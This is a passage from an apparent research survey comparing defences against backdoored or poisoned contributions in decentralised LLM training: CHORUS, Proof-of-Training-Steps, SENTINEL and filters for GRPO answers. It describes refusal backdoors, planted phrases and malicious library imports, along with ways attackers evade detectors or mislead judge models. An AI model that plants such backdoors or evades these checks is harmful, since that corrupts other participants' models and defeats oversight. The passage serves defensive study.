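|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 75.0% / 37.3% | 100% / 0.1% |
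| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 92.1% / 34.3% | 100% / 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 96.8% / 35.0% | 100% / 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 96.3% / 35.7% | 100% / 4.7% |

CHORUS lowers the attack's success rate from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, about what a defence that knew the attacker's identity would achieve. Its detection rate was perfect across 864 verdicts, but these come from only 12 training runs with one attacker each.

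AlignIns also stops the backdoor in three of the four settings. Its poor average in the first row comes from one of the three runs, in which an honest node ended up fully backdoored. Its main weakness is that it rejects about a third of honest adapters. The value furthest from the median is always at least one standard deviation away, so a limit of one standard deviation rejects at least one adapter in almost every round, much like the mean threshold of Li and colleagues. Biswas and colleagues used the default limit, and a wider one might have worked better.

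Biswas and colleagues also tried the weight classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Trained with true labels, it caught an attacker that ignored its neighbours' adapters but still missed all 22 adapters from an attacker that averaged them into its own, as honest nodes do. That second attacker's own backdoor worked 100% of the time. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the classifier detected the missing averaging rather than the backdoor. Probes in ordinary federations may have the same problem, because a malicious client there normally starts each round from the shared model and so resembles the second attacker. LoRA-Probe uses direction rather than spectral statistics, so it might not fail this way.

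#### What CHORUS can miss

CHORUS looks for refusals using a list of 18 phrases, such as "I cannot". Biswas and colleagues didn't test it on backdoors that produce other outputs. CHORUS also has no test for training on harmful answers, which makes a model refuse less. The attacker in the experiments always used the same refusal. If an attacker varied the wording, the second test might not find a single common phrase.

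Biswas and colleagues tested an attacker that trained against the first test. By round 15, its adapter refused at most 17% of the test prompts and would have passed that test, but the second still caught it. They did not test an attacker that trained against both.

The vote works only if most of each node's neighbours are honest. CHORUS caught every poisoned adapter with up to three attackers among the 16 nodes, but no honest node had more than one malicious neighbour. The tests also make training take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long, although the extra messages are tiny.

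### Repeating part of the training

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) present Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method for an organisation to check its own developers' training instead of the finished weights. After each training step, the trainer gives an auditor the new weights, the batch of data and all the settings. The auditor repeats the step from the same starting weights, but only for the model's last layers, and compares the two results. If they differ by more than honest runs normally do, the auditor rejects the step.

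This shortcut works for a single step because the gradient depends only on the weights at the start of the step, so the last layers should come out the same whether or not the auditor updates the earlier ones. Over several steps, the auditor's outdated early layers cause errors that build up and make the check less reliable.

Seddik and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Checking only the output layer was up to three times as fast as the training step. On most models, the distance rose noticeably when the trainer claimed a batch was clean but 10% of it was poisoned. On Llama-3.2-1B, the output layer showed this rise only at 50%, but including a few more layers made it visible at lower rates. A refusal backdoor already worked 56% of the time on that model at 10% poisoning. They report distances rather than error rates, which makes an auditor's error rate hard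 to estimate.

The method detects a false account of the training, not the poison itself. If the trainer declares the poisoned batch, the auditor gets matching weights and has to find the poison by reading the data. The method also requires identical hardware and doesn't suit LoRA, which normally leaves the output layer unchanged.

In a federation, recomputation could verify the nine local steps that a Step-Level server otherwise has to trust, but the client would have to share its private data.

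### Watching signals between parts of a split model

Participants can also divide a model among themselves, with each computing a few layers. They pass activations forwards and gradients backwards, so a malicious participant can corrupt the signals without sending any weight update. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a moving average of normal signals:

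$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

Here $\bar h_t$ is the average signal from that stage's workers at step $t$, and $\beta$ is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. The verifier compares each worker's signal with the previous average, using four distance measures, and bans workers that deviate repeatedly. It learns the normal range during the first 1,000 steps, when all workers are honest.

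The table shows some results for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Lower loss means a better model, and training without an attack ended at a loss of about 3.82.

| Attack | Malicious workers caught | Loss with Sentinel | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Subtle noise in place of gradients | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
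| Signs of 10% of gradient entries flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

Sentinel misses the last attack completely, but the attack does little damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that undetected workers can shift the final model only by an amount proportional to the detection threshold. Like Li and colleagues' argument about visible damage, this result gives little assurance against backdoors, which Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge remain a separate threat.

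The verifiers run on ordinary processors at an estimated $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker's graphics card. Having a second worker repeat every calculation would catch every attack but halve the training speed. Sentinel needs honest workers in the first and last stages and an honest majority in every other stage. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it caught only 69% of the malicious workers, though the final loss was just 0.05 above that of a run without attacks.

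### When the contributions are texts

In decentralised reinforcement learning, participants may exchange only written answers, which leaves a weight probe nothing to read. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, study a method called GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each question and an automatic check gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

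$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. For example, if two of four answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer gets $\hat A_i = 1$. That value applies to every word in the answer. An attacker can therefore submit a correct answer with something planted in the reasoning, and the other participants' models learn both.

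When a quarter of the participants were malicious, the honest participants' models inserted the phrase "All hail to the thief" in nearly all their answers within 40 training iterations. Other attacks taught the models to say that 2 + 2 = 5, to import a code library the attacker controlled, or to write needlessly long answers.

Blagoev and colleagues propose two filters. In the first, each participant runs the incoming answers through its own model and rejects any answer containing a word that isn't among the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. This takes one pass through the model but requires all participants to have identical models. The filter stopped the planted phrase and the code library. It failed against the false sum, presumably because "5" is a plausible continuation, and against long answers, which the attacker had generated with the model itself.

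The second filter asks another language model to judge each answer. The table shows how many answers different judges accepted.

| Judge | Planted phrase | False sum | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning before its verdict | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, verdict only | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning before its verdict | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

The judge in the first row protected the models best but rejected a quarter of the good answers. The larger judge often missed the planted phrase, perhaps because it mainly assessed the mathematics. Long answers passed this filter too, and the simplest remedy is a length limit. None of the attackers tried to evade either filter, but an attacker could add text to an answer to mislead the judge.

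### Comparison with a weight probe

| Check | What the checker needs | Added cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight probe | Each update and labelled examples | About 3% more training time, plus the simulation | Attacks similar to the labelled examples |
| Proofs under secure aggregation | Proofs from clients, but not their updates | Cryptographic work that grows with the update | Updates that are too long or have extreme values |
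| CHORUS | Each adapter and a trusted adapter of one's own | 3.0 to 4.1 times the run time | Refusal backdoors |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | The training data, all settings and identical hardware | From about a third of each training step | Training that differs from what the trainer declared |
| Sentinel | All signals between stages and an honest start | Cheap additional machines | Disruption of training |
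| Text filters | The answers, and an identical model or a judge | One pass through a model, or a judge's verdict | Improbable or visibly wrong text |

Using a probe takes by far the least computation of any way to examine a client's weights for a known attack, and Tao and colleagues provide the only test here against harmful-answer training. If the clients insist on secure aggregation, the server can use only the proofs. A server that can see each update could combine a probe with behavioural tests, and save time by testing only the clients that the probe scores as moderately suspicious. This approach would miss attacks that the probe scores as harmless, so the server should also test some clients at random.

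To detect updates that train the model to give harmful answers, the server would need different test prompts from those in CHORUS. It could add each client's update to a separate copy of the shared model, ask each copy dangerous questions and compare how often they refuse. This would need no labelled updates and would measure the harm directly. However, ten local steps may change the answers too little to notice, and nobody appears to have tried this test.
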